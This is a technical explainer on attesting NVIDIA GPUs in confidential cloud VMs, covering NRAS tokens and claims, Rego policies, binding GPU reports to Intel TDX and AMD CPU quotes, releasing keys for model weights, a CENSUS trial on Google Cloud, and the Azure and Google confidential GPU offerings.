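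NVIDIA also controls access to the online services. It announced that from 15 August 2025 all three would require keys tied to an account, with slower service for requests without one. Customers without a commercial license may use the services only to develop a confidential computing product, not to sell one. NVIDIA also collects requesters' IP addresses and identifiers unique to each GPU. It can therefore build a record of which chips are being attested and from where, which the cloud's customers may not want it to have.

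### What a token contains

NRAS returns its results as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed statements about a device. Each statement in it is called a claim. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its claims describes the structure as one overall token for the request and a separate token for each device. Here is a shortened version of Intel's sample, in which the claims for the two B200s appear unpacked:

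```
{
  "x-nvidia-overall-att-result": true,
  "submods": {
    "GPU-0": ["DIGEST", ["SHA-256", "4c68…1a6f"]],
    "GPU-1": ["DIGEST", ["SHA-256", "2ff0…d4f9"]]
  },
  "claim_details": {
    "GPU-0": {
      "ueid": "8372…1204",
      "hwmodel": "GB100",
      "eat_nonce": "dfd2…5949",
      "measres": "success",
      "secboot": true,
      "dbgstat": "disabled",
      "x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version": "590.48.01",
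      "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match": true
    },
    "GPU-1": { "ueid": "3129…8465", … }
  }
}
```

The `submods` entries are hashes of the per-device results. If someone replaced the result for GPU-1 with one from a healthier chip, the new result's hash would not match the one in the signed overall token.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the rest. `measres` is "success" when the measurements in the report match those in the reference files, which is step 7 above. `secboot` records whether secure boot is enabled, and `dbgstat` records whether the chip's debugging facilities are enabled. `ueid` identifies the device, so it differs between the two GPUs, and a relying party can compare it with a list of chips it expects.

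The claim `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` is true when the nonce in the GPU's report matches the nonce supplied by whoever submitted the evidence. An attacker could submit last month's report with last month's nonce, and the two would match. The key server therefore has to compare `eat_nonce` with the nonce it generated itself.

Some definitions are out of date. NVIDIA defines the architecture check as true when the GPU is an Ampere or a Hopper, but it is also true for both Blackwell chips in Intel's sample. A more serious gap is that no version 3.0 claim indicates whether confidential mode is on. The measurements cover that setting, so a relying party has to infer it from matching measurements. A separate claim would have been useful, since NVIDIA now also offers attestation for GPUs that are not in confidential mode.

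### Turning claims into a yes or no

Even when a token's overall result is "true", the relying party still has to decide whether to accept it. NVIDIA's software lets the relying party write its own rules in Rego, a language for policies that a program evaluates automatically. The software passes the policy a list with one set of claims per device. The policy has to define a rule called `nv_match`, which starts as false and becomes true only if all its conditions hold. If it stays false, the software reports that attestation failed.

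The example in the command reference accepts a request if every device is a GPU, has secure boot on and has debugging disabled. The hospital would probably want more. It could require a driver release from its approved list, since an outdated release with a known flaw will still match its own reference values. It could also check the devices' identifiers and how many there are. NVIDIA's example doesn't check the number, so a VM with eight GPUs could present evidence for only one and pass.

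A second example shows that these rules take some care to write correctly. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* gives a policy meant to confirm that all measurements match, with `measres` as a condition. But `measres` holds text, either "success" or "fail", and Rego counts any value except false as satisfying a condition, so "fail" would satisfy it too. The policy would therefore accept a GPU whose measurements did not match, unless the software had already rejected it at an earlier step. The condition should require that `measres` equal "success".

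Even that comparison depends on the version of the claims. In version 1.0 of the claims from NRAS, a good result was "comparison-successful". Version 3.0 also splits up bundled claims. It replaces version 2.0's single true-or-false claim for an entire certificate chain with separate fields for the chain's status, expiry date and OCSP response, so a policy can treat an expired certificate differently from a revoked one.

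The customer can also loosen the verifier itself. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* includes settings to accept certificates that are "on hold" and to skip the nonce that protects against replayed OCSP responses. A relying party that receives only a yes cannot tell which settings were in force. The full claims help because they include the result of the OCSP nonce check and a warning when a certificate is on hold.

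### NRAS since 2023

According to its *Releases* (2025), NVIDIA launched NRAS on 29 July 2023 for the H100 only. The next release, on 7 August 2024, let customers have several GPUs checked in one request. It also covered NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs within a server. This was an early-access version, and NVIDIA had not yet released the matching customer software.

NVIDIA made the multi-device interface stable in v3.0, on 22 October 2024. According to the release notes, that version also fixed a bug in which some failed checks returned a device's error under the wrong name. The bug could have affected a policy that looked up each device by name. NVIDIA added Blackwell support on 29 January 2025 and the more detailed version 3.0 claims on 2 April. The last release on the list, v4.0.6 of 5 August 2025, changed how customers present their access keys and broke compatibility with older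 software.

Checking several devices at once raises the further question of whether the GPUs and switches are connected to each other. The newest claims have optional fields for this. A GPU's claims can include identifiers for its links to the switches, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a matching field for switches. A relying party could compare the two sets of identifiers to confirm that the devices belong to one machine.

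NVIDIA gives some customers pre-release drivers and marks the certificates for the drivers' reference files as on hold, a temporary form of revocation. Until v3.3, released on 5 December 2024, NRAS let GPUs with such drivers pass. Since then, they have passed only if the customer opts in. A passing token from before that date could therefore have been issued for a GPU running a driver that NVIDIA had not yet fully released.

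The notes for three of the 2025 releases also list fixes for security vulnerabilities in the service, but don't describe the vulnerabilities. These flaws were in the verifier, not the GPU, and a customer who had relied on earlier tokens could not tell whether they mattered.

NVIDIA has also changed the customer's side of the software, releasing version 1.0.0 of a new attestation toolkit in January 2026 and version 1.2.0 in March (NVIDIA, 2026). It will end support for two of the older nvTrust tools, the Python toolkit and the original local verifier, on 15 September 2026 (NVIDIA, *Releases*, 2026). Customers who built on either have to move to the new toolkit.

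### What could a third party check without NVIDIA?

NVIDIA designs the chip and writes its firmware. It also certifies the chip's key, publishes the values that count as healthy, decides which certificates to revoke and runs the usual verifier. NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. The result is independent of the cloud operator, as the hospital needs, but it still depends on NVIDIA.

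A third party can do some of this work. NVIDIA (2023) offers its root and intermediate device certificates for download, the report follows a published standard, and the nvTrust verifier is open source. Anyone with a stored root certificate could confirm, without connecting to NVIDIA, that a genuine NVIDIA chip signed a given report in response to a given nonce, and could read the chip's identity and its driver and VBIOS versions.

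With reference files saved in advance, the third party could also compare the measurements. It could even build its own baseline by recording the hashes from GPUs it had set up itself, then flag any machine that differed. That would detect a change but not show whether it was harmful. The third party also could not learn about new revocations, tell what a hash stood for, or confirm that the firmware behind it was sound.

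Existing alternatives stop well short of this. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* presents an open-source library that collects the evidence with its own code but sends it to NRAS for the verdict. Alibaba Cloud's *EAT profile of the remote attestation service* (2026) describes a verifier that goes further and issues results under Alibaba's own name. Those results include claims about whether the verifier obtained the driver and VBIOS reference files and whether their signatures were valid, so Alibaba is still comparing the evidence against NVIDIA's values.

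A different verifier would therefore catch a mistake or a dishonest answer from NRAS, but not dishonesty by NVIDIA itself. If NVIDIA certified a fake chip, or published reference values for firmware with a hidden back door, every step of the check would succeed, whoever ran it. Someone outside the company would have to examine the firmware and publish their own reference values to catch that. The file format would allow outside reference values, but the GPU's firmware is closed, and NVIDIA has not explained what most of the 64 records measure.

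## How is the GPU's report joined to the CPU's?

A passing GPU result shows the hospital's key server that a genuine NVIDIA chip with known firmware answered its nonce. The result doesn't cover the program that will send scans to that chip, and a malicious program could copy every scan to a disk that the operator can read. The CPU can sign a report of which software started in the confidential VM, but that report doesn't cover the GPU. Intel therefore writes in its documentation that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, and recommends checking both the CPU and the GPU.

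### What the CPU's report contains

Intel calls the signed report of a TDX machine a quote. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes how a VM gets one. Software in the VM asks the CPU for a local report, which only programs on the same machine can check. A small Intel program called the Quoting Enclave, which runs outside the VM under SGX protection, converts the local report into a quote. It signs the quote with a key that it derives from a secret in the CPU's fuses. Intel certifies that key through a chain that ends at its own root authority, much as NVIDIA does for the GPU.

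These are the fields that matter most to a relying party:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | A hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps the host out of the VM |
| MRTD | A hash of the VM's initial memory, typically its virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Four registers that record further software as the VM boots and runs |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the VM can fill as it likes |
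| Debug attribute | Whether the host can read the VM's memory and processor state |

MRTD, the launch measurement, typically covers only the firmware, so it stays the same when someone installs a different operating system. The RTMR registers, which work like the GPU's measurement registers, hold measurements of the kernel and the software loaded after it. A hospital that checked only MRTD would learn almost nothing about the software handling its scans.

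REPORTDATA lets the VM add its own data to what the CPU signs, such as the hospital's nonce or a hash of a public key that the VM has just generated. The CPU doesn't check this data. Its signature shows only that software in this VM supplied it, so the data is only as trustworthy as the software that the other fields identify.

AMD's SEV-SNP report is simpler. It has one launch measurement and a similar 64-byte field, and the CPU's secure processor signs it. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential VMs, accepts evidence from Intel or AMD and describes the signing key as rooted in hardware. SEV-SNP has no equivalent of Intel's runtime registers, so the report alone shows how the VM started but not what it loaded later.

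Some clouds add a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to the VM. A physical TPM is a small security chip that records what a computer loads during startup. The virtual version does the same job in software, so the customer also has to trust whatever runs it. On Azure, the virtual TPM's evidence includes whether secure boot and kernel debugging were enabled.

### Does this GPU serve this VM?

Intel or AMD certifies the key that signs the CPU's report, and NVIDIA certifies the key that signs the GPU's. Neither signature covers the other device, so a verifier needs other evidence that the two are connected. This is known as the binding problem.

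Matching nonces show only that the CPU and GPU responded to the same request. Suppose the hospital let a program on the host collect both reports. The operator could start the approved VM with a GPU whose confidential mode is off, and keep a properly configured H100 in another rack. The program would pass the nonce to the CPU running the VM and to the distant H100. Both reports would be genuine and recent, and both would contain the right nonce, but the scans would go to the unprotected GPU.

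The usual answer is to have the software in the VM collect the GPU's report, because the GPU's encrypted SPDM session ends at the driver there, as ACM Queue notes. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The CPU's report shows that the VM started from a known image, which contains NVIDIA's driver and an attestation program.
2. The driver opens the encrypted session with the GPU that the host has attached to the VM.
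3. The attestation program sends the nonce to that GPU through the driver and gets the report back the same way.
4. The image contains no code that would send data to any other GPU, or to this one before the check has passed.

The operator can no longer choose which GPU's report accompanies the CPU's. It could still forward the whole session to the distant H100, but then the scans would go there too, encrypted with keys that only the driver and that H100 share, so the hospital would lose only some speed.

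The argument depends heavily on the CPU's report. Since the GPU's report does not cover the kernel driver, the CPU's measurements have to cover both the driver and the attestation program, and the image has to prevent anyone from replacing them after startup. If an administrator can log in later and install another driver, the launch measurement will not show the change. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can skip the VM, make any claims about the GPU, and attach a genuine report from any H100. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, which a later section covers.

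*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. NVIDIA's instructions do not support this, since they rely on software in the VM to put the GPU in the ready state. CENSUS found that the attestation report does not show the ready state, so a remote party cannot confirm that the VM waited for validation.

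A VM can make the link easier to check by including the GPU's report, or a hash of it, in the data the CPU signs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of machines with many different owners. Software in each VM gets a signed report on the GPUs, then places it, with some details about the machine, in the user-data field of the TDX quote. The field is only 64 bytes long, so in practice it can hold only a hash of this material. If someone later substitutes another GPU's report, it won't match the hash. But the CPU will sign a hash of any report the VM supplies, so the verifier still has to trust the software that supplied it.

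Other designs have the hardware identify the connection. *Composite Enclaves* (2020) describes protected programs that span several devices. Each program's report comes with a list of the other parts connected to it. The device's report and the program's report both record the region of physical memory that the device and the program share, so a verifier can compare the two. The H100's report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, has no field that identifies the VM the GPU serves.

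Standards work is moving in a similar direction. In the IETF's September draft *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), one trusted component on the machine signs hashes of the evidence from all the other devices. The hashes would reveal any substitution even if an untrusted program had collected the evidence. This would show that the devices are in the same machine, but the hospital would also need to know that its VM was running there. Another IETF draft defines a standard format for a device to prove its identity and firmware to the VM it is assigned to.

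### One token for both

Without a joint service, the relying party has to use one verifier for the CPU and another for the GPU. Composite attestation combines the two checks into one result. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues from Intel and NVIDIA, 2023) describes a design for this that uses Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verifier.

In their design, an application in the VM makes a single call to Intel's client software. The client gets a signed nonce from Trust Authority and uses it to request evidence from the GPU through the driver. It then sends the evidence to Trust Authority, which checks the CPU's part itself and forwards the GPU's part to NRAS. NRAS returns a signed token, and Trust Authority checks the signature and puts the token inside one of its own. The authors offered a second route, in which the client calls NRAS directly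 and gets separate tokens, but they recommended the combined one because it was simpler.

The current version, which Intel documented in June 2026, follows the same route and accepts up to eight GPUs in a request. If NRAS doesn't respond, Trust Authority issues no token, and if the delay is long, the nonce can expire. Intel now offers the option of running NVIDIA's check locally, which avoids the call to NRAS but still requires NVIDIA's data.

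Intel's signature binds the two results into one statement, so nobody can pair a CPU result from one day with a GPU result from another. The token has no claim that the GPU is attached to the VM, and Intel's documentation allows for a GPU on a remote server, provided that its driver runs on that server. To establish the connection, the relying party has to confirm from the VM's measurements that the VM was running software that would report only on its own GPU.

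It also has to judge the CPU's half for itself. Intel's sample token gives an overall result of "true", but that result covers only the GPUs. The same token lists the CPU platform's status as "OutOfDate", with six security advisories that apply to it. A policy that checked only the overall result would accept this machine. The sample token is valid for five minutes, which limits how long anyone can reuse it.

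Each verifier has its own format for results, so a customer who changes verifier has to rewrite its policies. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format, but only for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. The authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA but submitted it to the IETF as individuals, and the IETF's page for the May version showed no route towards publication as a standard. The July version expires in January 2027 unless they replace it.

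The proposed token has one part for the TDX quote, another for the Azure VM's boot record from its virtual TPM, and one for each GPU. Each part separates what the device reported from what the verifier concluded. The GPU parts fix two weaknesses in NVIDIA's version 3.0 claims. A "purpose" claim states the setting in which the GPU produced its evidence, for example confidential mode with bounce buffers, so the relying party no longer has to infer this from the measurements. The results also group the measurements under names such as "GB100 Fuses", whereas NVIDIA's reference files have only numbers.

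The profile also has a claim for binding, `ear_all_submods_bound`, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Intel's token lacks such a statement. But the claim is optional, and Kostal and colleagues give no method for establishing that it is true. Two verifiers could report "true" after quite different checks, so a relying party has to find out how its verifier reached that answer.

Kostal and colleagues say the relying party should release secrets only if every component passes. They also require that the set of components stay the same after startup, so someone has to block any attempt to plug in another GPU while the VM is running. The attestation result describes the moment when the devices produced their evidence, so any later change requires a new attestation.

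They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data with one another over NVLink. The assumption holds for a model that fits on one GPU, but developers usually split larger models across several GPUs that exchange data constantly. The profile would need to change to cover that use, even on Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

The draft's sample token also shows why a relying party should check more than the overall status. That status is "affirming", the format's term for a pass, and the binding claim is "true". Yet the TDX platform is out of date, and the verifier found no reference values for two groups of GPU measurements, including the fuses. The sample was probably assembled by hand, since it identifies the GPU as a Hopper in one place and a Blackwell in another. A real verifier might treat these findings more strictly, but the format doesn't require it to.

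### From a nonce to the key for the weights

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to run it on eight rented GPUs. It encrypts the weights with a key *K*, stores the encrypted file in the cloud and keeps *K* on its own key server. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference design for confidential VMs, gives the order of events. Existing software, such as the open-source program Trustee, can act as the key server. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default.

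The company first builds the VM image, containing the program that runs the model, NVIDIA's driver and the attestation software. Everything in the image that can see the decrypted weights has to be trustworthy, so the company leaves out remote login and debugging tools. It then works out the measurements that a VM started from this image should show and uses them as its reference values.

The exchange below follows NVIDIA's sequence, but NVIDIA requires only that the evidence be tied to the nonce. Steps 2 and 4 add a temporary key, as in Kostal and colleagues' format, and a hash of the GPUs' reports, as in the decentralized network.

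1. The VM starts and asks for *K*. The key server sends it a fresh nonce *n*.
2. The VM generates a temporary key pair. It will send the public key *p* to the server, and the private key never leaves its protected memory.
3. The driver passes *n* to the eight GPUs and collects their signed reports, *G*.
4. The VM computes *d* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *p* ‖ *G*), which is exactly 64 bytes long, and puts *d* in the REPORTDATA field. The Quoting Enclave signs a quote that contains *d* and the VM's measurements.
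5. The VM sends the quote, *G*, *p* and the certificates to the key server, which passes the evidence to the verifiers and receives a CPU result and a GPU result.
6. The key server computes *d* again from its own copy of *n* and from the *p* and *G* that it received. If this matches the value in the quote, the VM that the CPU measured chose that key and collected those reports.
7. The key server applies its policy to the results.
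8. If the policy passes, the server encrypts *K* with *p* and sends it. The VM decrypts *K*, uses it to decrypt the weights, and loads them onto the GPUs through the encrypted sessions.

The host carries all of these messages but cannot read the secrets in them. If it replaces *p* with its own key in step 5, *d* no longer matches.

A policy for step 7 might look like this. It uses the claim names from Intel's composite token, and the hashes are shortened.

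```
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == "91eb…"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr1 == "70c3…"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == "3142…"
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.tdx.attester_tcb_status == "UpToDate"
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
    count(input.nvgpu.claim_details) == 8
    every gpu in input.nvgpu.claim_details {
        gpu.secboot == true
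        gpu.dbgstat == "disabled"
        gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"] == "590.48.01"
    }
}
```

The first three conditions identify the VM's firmware and software, and the next two reject a VM that the host can debug and a CPU platform with known unpatched flaws. The rest apply to the GPUs. The count prevents the VM from presenting fewer than eight results, although a stricter policy would also require eight different device identifiers. Intel's sample token would fail this policy because it lists an out-of-date platform and only two GPUs. The company could read the advisories and accept them, but it would have to write that into the policy.

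The policy protects *K* only if the list of reference values can be trusted. In NVIDIA's version of this process for containers (packaged applications), the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register the values. But the arrangement is meant to guard against the operator. If the operator can add the hash of its own image to the list, the key server will release *K* to that image. The company therefore needs to control the list, or at least approve every change.

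After step 8, the company cannot take *K* back from a running VM. Yeluri and colleagues note that a customer can repeat attestation periodically, which would catch some changes after startup, but a VM that already has the weights would keep them until it shut down. CENSUS compared two methods for unlocking encrypted disks when a VM starts. If the VM must ask an outside key server at each start, the owner can refuse. If the VM's virtual TPM keeps the key and releases it whenever the measurements match, the VM can start without a network connection, and the owner cannot revoke the key.

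NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* warns that attestation can confirm that the approved program is running but does not remove vulnerabilities from it. If the model's program had a bug that let a user read its memory, the key server would still release *K* to it. Attestation also does not protect connections between applications, which need their own encryption.

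### A trial on Google Cloud

In April 2025 CENSUS published its attempt to build a complete chain of this kind on preview versions of Google Cloud's A3 machines, which combined Intel CPUs supporting TDX with H100s. Intel's composite attestation did not work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so the researchers connected the two reports themselves.

They wrote a server program that ran inside the VM and a client that ran outside it. The client sent a nonce. The server generated a key pair and a certificate, and put the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the REPORTDATA field of a TDX quote. The client verified the quote's chain of signatures up to Intel's root certificate, compared the measurements with known values, and confirmed the nonce and the hash. It then opened an encrypted web connection and checked that the server was using the same certificate. This showed that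 the client was connected to the VM described in the quote.

The client asked for the GPU's attestation over that connection. The server confirmed that confidential mode was on, that the GPU was not in its developer setting and that it was ready. It then obtained a token from NRAS and sent it to the client. The client checked the token against its own policy and uploaded its workload through the same connection.

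The researchers concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. Starting from a standard Ubuntu image, they predicted the value of one runtime register, RTMR1, and it matched the live quote. They reproduced MRTD with a tool from Google. They also rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave from source and got the same hash as Intel's signed version, so an outsider could confirm what that program contained. These results are useful because they don't rely on a vendor's verdict. For the GPU, the researchers relied on NVIDIA's verdict through NRAS and did not reproduce any of NVIDIA's reference values.

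The link between the two reports was weaker than in the worked example. The server in the VM, not the client, generated the GPU's nonce, and the GPU's report was not part of the quote. The client therefore had to trust the server to request a fresh report from the right GPU. That is reasonable if the CPU's measurements cover the server program and the driver it uses.

In this trial, the researchers installed the NVIDIA drivers with a script that ran when the VM first started, so the launch measurement could not have included them. They recommended checking the driver with IMA or dm-verity but did not describe using either. Based on the published account, the client could not have detected a tampered driver, even though the whole connection between the VM and the GPU ran through it.

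Other gaps were outside the researchers' control. Google supplied the VM's virtual firmware as a signed program without source code. A matching MRTD showed that the VM had started with Google's firmware, but not that the firmware was safe, and Google was the operator the VM was supposed to keep out. Intel's TDX module posed a similar problem. The quote contained the module's hash, but at the time Intel gave outsiders no way to build the module and reproduce the hash.

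The study also concluded that Intel could derive the private key that certifies a CPU's signing key, because of the way it issues certificates, and so could sign an altered quote that would pass every check. The researchers considered this unlikely. They also found a bug in Trust Authority, which they reported to Intel, and advised customers to compare each token with the original quote. This comparison can catch a faulty service, but it would not catch a quote that Intel had forged with the expected measurements already in place.

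## Which clouds have offered attested GPUs since 2023, and on what terms?

Google and Microsoft both rent out confidential VMs with a GPU that signs its own report. Google still offered its A3 machine only as a preview when CENSUS ran its trial. Microsoft had been selling a comparable machine for about seven months by the time the results came out. AWS also offers attestation for machines with GPUs, but it checks the software, not the GPU.

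The table lists Microsoft's and Google's offers in the order in which the previews opened.

| Offer | GPU | CPU technology | GPUs per VM | Preview | General availability | Where | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | H100 NVL, 94 GB | AMD SEV-SNP | 1 | 15 November 2023, by sign-up | 24 September 2024 | East US 2 and West Europe at launch | VM: Microsoft's service by default. GPU: NVIDIA's verifiers |
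| Google A3 | H100 | Intel TDX | 1 | October 2024, probably by invitation; 25 April 2025, public | 31 July 2025 | Three zones, two in the US and one in Europe | VM: the customer or Intel. GPU: the customer, with NVIDIA's reference values |
| Google G4 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | AMD SEV | 1 | 16 June 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Every region with ordinary G4 machines | VM: Google's service or the customer. GPU: the customer, with NVIDIA's reference values |
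| Azure on Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rubin | NVIDIA's Vera CPU | Not announced | 17 November 2026, "technology preview" | None yet | Not announced | Not announced |

### Azure's single H100

Microsoft invited customers to sign up for its H100 preview less than four months after NVIDIA's white paper. The company's *Preview* (2023) promised little loss of speed and no changes to customers' code. Microsoft's earlier A100 trial had offered up to four GPUs, but in a VM that relied on secure boot and a virtual TPM. The new VM had only one GPU and used AMD's SEV-SNP to protect its memory.

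General availability, when a cloud company opens a product to all its customers, came ten months later. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) listed two regions, one in the eastern United States and one in western Europe. Su's announcement for NVIDIA, *Now in General Availability*, called Azure the first cloud provider to offer confidential computing on H100s.

The machine comes in one size, which according to Microsoft has one H100 NVL GPU with 94 GB of memory, 40 AMD Genoa processor cores and 320 GiB of main memory. A model's weights often take two bytes each, so 94 GB could hold about 47 billion of them, with no room left for the scans or for intermediate results. Hande recommended the machine for "small-to-medium sized models" such as Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, and Llama 2. Two months earlier, Meta had released a version of Llama with 405 billion weights, which at two bytes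 each would have needed at least nine of these GPUs.

### How a tenant checks an Azure machine

Microsoft leaves it to the tenant to start attestation from inside the VM and to hold back its keys until the check has passed. The VM and the GPU go to different verifiers, so the tenant ends up with two results:

1. The tenant creates the VM, installs NVIDIA's driver and sets up GPU attestation. Microsoft keeps the instructions for this in a separate guide to configuring confidential GPUs.
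2. A program in the VM gathers evidence about the VM. Microsoft publishes sample code in C++ for this, which runs on Ubuntu or Windows. Tenants can reuse the code in their own workload or in a client program.
3. The program sends the evidence to a verifier, which returns a signed token. The usual choice is Microsoft Azure Attestation, an online service that Microsoft runs. It is the default in NVFlare's *Azure Confidential Virtual Machine Deployment Guide*, written for NVIDIA's open-source software for training one model across several sites.
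4. The tenant decodes the token and reads its claims. The NVFlare guide gives commands that print the token's header and contents as readable text. Decoding does not check the signature, so a key server has to do that separately.
5. The tenant requests the GPU's report with a fresh nonce and passes it to NRAS or to NVIDIA's local verifier. In NVIDIA's sample code for the local verifier, the addresses of the services for revocation and reference values are settings, so a tenant could point them elsewhere.
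6. If the tenant accepts both results, it sets the GPU to ready, releases its keys and starts the application.

The hospital uses a confidential VM so that it doesn't have to trust Microsoft, but if it relies on the default service in step 3, Microsoft signs the statement that Microsoft's machine is sound. The hospital could instead check the underlying SEV-SNP report itself, since AMD's processor signs it, but it would then have to run its own verifier and maintain its own reference values.

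The key server must also check what kind of VM the token describes. Microsoft's sample can also run on VMs with "trusted launch", which provides secure boot and a virtual TPM but does not encrypt memory. A genuine token could therefore come from a machine whose memory the host can read.

A policy that accepts only the VBIOS version on a tenant's first machine might reject the next machine, even if both are genuine. Hande's test machine ran version 96.00.88.00.11, while the server that Gu and colleagues tested ran 96.00.61.00.01.

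Kostal and colleagues proposed a composite format that would give the tenant one result instead of two. It would also include a hash of the rules that the verifier applied to the Azure VM, so the key server could tell which policy the VM had passed. But the draft covers only Intel TDX machines, and Azure's generally available confidential GPU machine uses AMD processors. They were probably preparing for an Azure machine that Microsoft had not yet announced.

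### Which GPUs has Azure added since?

Microsoft seems to have added no further attested GPU options for two years. Its July 2025 specification still lists only one size, with one H100. In a later post about confidential inference "at production scale", Microsoft again names the H100 series as the hardware, now combined with a partner's software for protecting prompts.

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced a technology preview of confidential computing on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs (*Confidential AI at rack scale*, 2026). Azure thus appears to have gone from Hopper to Rubin without offering a confidential machine for Blackwell, the generation between them. Two days later, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) described the companies as still working to extend confidential computing to racks and to bare-metal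 servers, which a customer rents whole, without a hypervisor.

The change of hardware also affects whom a tenant has to trust. On the H100 machine, AMD vouches for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. NVIDIA designs both the CPU and the GPU in the Vera Rubin rack, so a tenant might depend on NVIDIA's certificates to check both.

### Google's two preview dates

Google announced its first confidential GPU machines on 10 April 2024, five months before Azure's reached general availability, but took much longer to deliver them. In *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads*, Lugani and Porter (2024) promised a private preview "later this year". In June, Young and Lugani (2024) offered interested customers only a sign-up form in *How Confidential Accelerators can boost AI workload security*.

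Editor's notes that Google later added to both posts list the H100 machine as in preview "as of October 2024", but Google Cloud's release notes, the official log of product changes, date the preview to 25 April 2025.

Both dates are probably right. Google had promised a private preview for 2024, which fits the October date, and the release notes would then record when the preview opened to the public. The CENSUS trial supports this reading, because the researchers published in the same month as the release note and must have had access for some time before. Google does not explain the difference.

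Azure's November 2023 preview was also open only to those who signed up, so October 2024 is the fairer date to compare it with, which puts Google about eleven months behind Microsoft. Google reached general availability ten months after Microsoft, on 31 July 2025 according to the release notes.

Google also delivered a smaller machine than its announcement had suggested. In April 2024 it linked the new machines to Protected PCIe, an NVIDIA feature for servers with several GPUs, but the one that went on sale, a3-highgpu-1g, has one H100.

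### What Google's terms allow

The A3 machines were first available in three zones, europe-west4-c, us-central1-a and us-east5-a (Young and Lugani, *From clicks to clusters*). A zone is a part of a region with its own data-center capacity. The same post reports that confidential VMs with TDX but no GPU had expanded to 21 zones in 10 regions. A customer in Asia, for instance, would have had to send its data to another continent to use the GPU version.

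Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* describes two ways to rent a confidential A3 machine, neither of which guarantees a machine for more than seven days. A "spot" machine is cheaper, but Google can take it back whenever it needs the capacity. Under "flex-start", the customer waits for a machine to come free and keeps it for between ten minutes and seven days, after which Google deletes it. Customers can't rent the confidential A3 on demand or reserve one in advance.

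For the hospital, this would make the A3 suitable for a research project but a poor choice for a diagnostic service that has to run every day. Each new machine needs a new attestation, so the service would go through key release at least once a week. Google also requires the VM to stop whenever the host needs maintenance, whereas some of its confidential VMs without GPUs can move to another host while running.

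The G4 machines come on easier terms. Customers can rent them on demand, by reservation, or through spot and flex-start. During the preview, Google waived a surcharge for confidential computing and an NVIDIA license fee, and said both would apply from general availability. The license fee means that NVIDIA charges for the security feature separately from the chip. Google lists the rates on a separate pricing page.

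Google says most AI workloads need no code changes, which may well be true of the program the customer runs, but the VM needs some preparation. After creating it, the customer logs in, installs NVIDIA's driver, turns on the Linux kernel's cryptographic functions so that the driver can communicate securely with the GPU, sets the driver to stay loaded, and reboots. As in the CENSUS trial, the launch measurement doesn't cover the driver, because the driver loads after the measurement is taken.

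### Kubernetes and Confidential Space

Many companies use Kubernetes instead of managing VMs one at a time. It spreads packaged applications over a cluster of machines called nodes. Google made its confidential nodes with H100s generally available at the same time as the VMs, and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of G4 nodes in June 2026. A customer can therefore run many confidential GPUs in one cluster, but each VM still has only one GPU.

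Google also offers Confidential Space, a ready-made environment built on confidential VMs, for organizations that want to combine data without showing it to one another. Several hospitals could use it to train a model on their pooled scans. Google designed it so that even the person who runs the workload is outside the trusted zone, which should make it much harder for an administrator to swap the driver after startup. Its H100 version was still in preview when the A3 machines went on general sale. Lugani and Narjala reported that it was generally available in June 2026.

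### The G4 and its weaker half

Google presented the G4 as the next step at its 2026 cloud conference. StorageReview called it the first public cloud offering of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. Google also began previewing Gemini models on Blackwell GPUs in Google Distributed Cloud, its product for customers who want the hardware closer to their data. Lugani and Narjala called the G4's "global scale" a game-changer, because customers can get the confidential version in every region that has the ordinary one.

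That wider access came with an older form of CPU protection. The G4 uses AMD's SEV, while the Azure machine uses SEV-SNP. Lugani and Porter had explained two years earlier that SEV-SNP adds memory integrity protection, which helps stop a hostile hypervisor from replaying old data or rearranging the VM's memory.

G4's attestation is also weaker. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes hardware-signed reports for SEV-SNP, from AMD's security processor, and for TDX, through Intel's module. For plain SEV, the signed evidence comes from a virtual TPM that Google manages. A G4 customer therefore gets a GPU report signed by NVIDIA's hardware and a VM report signed by Google's software.

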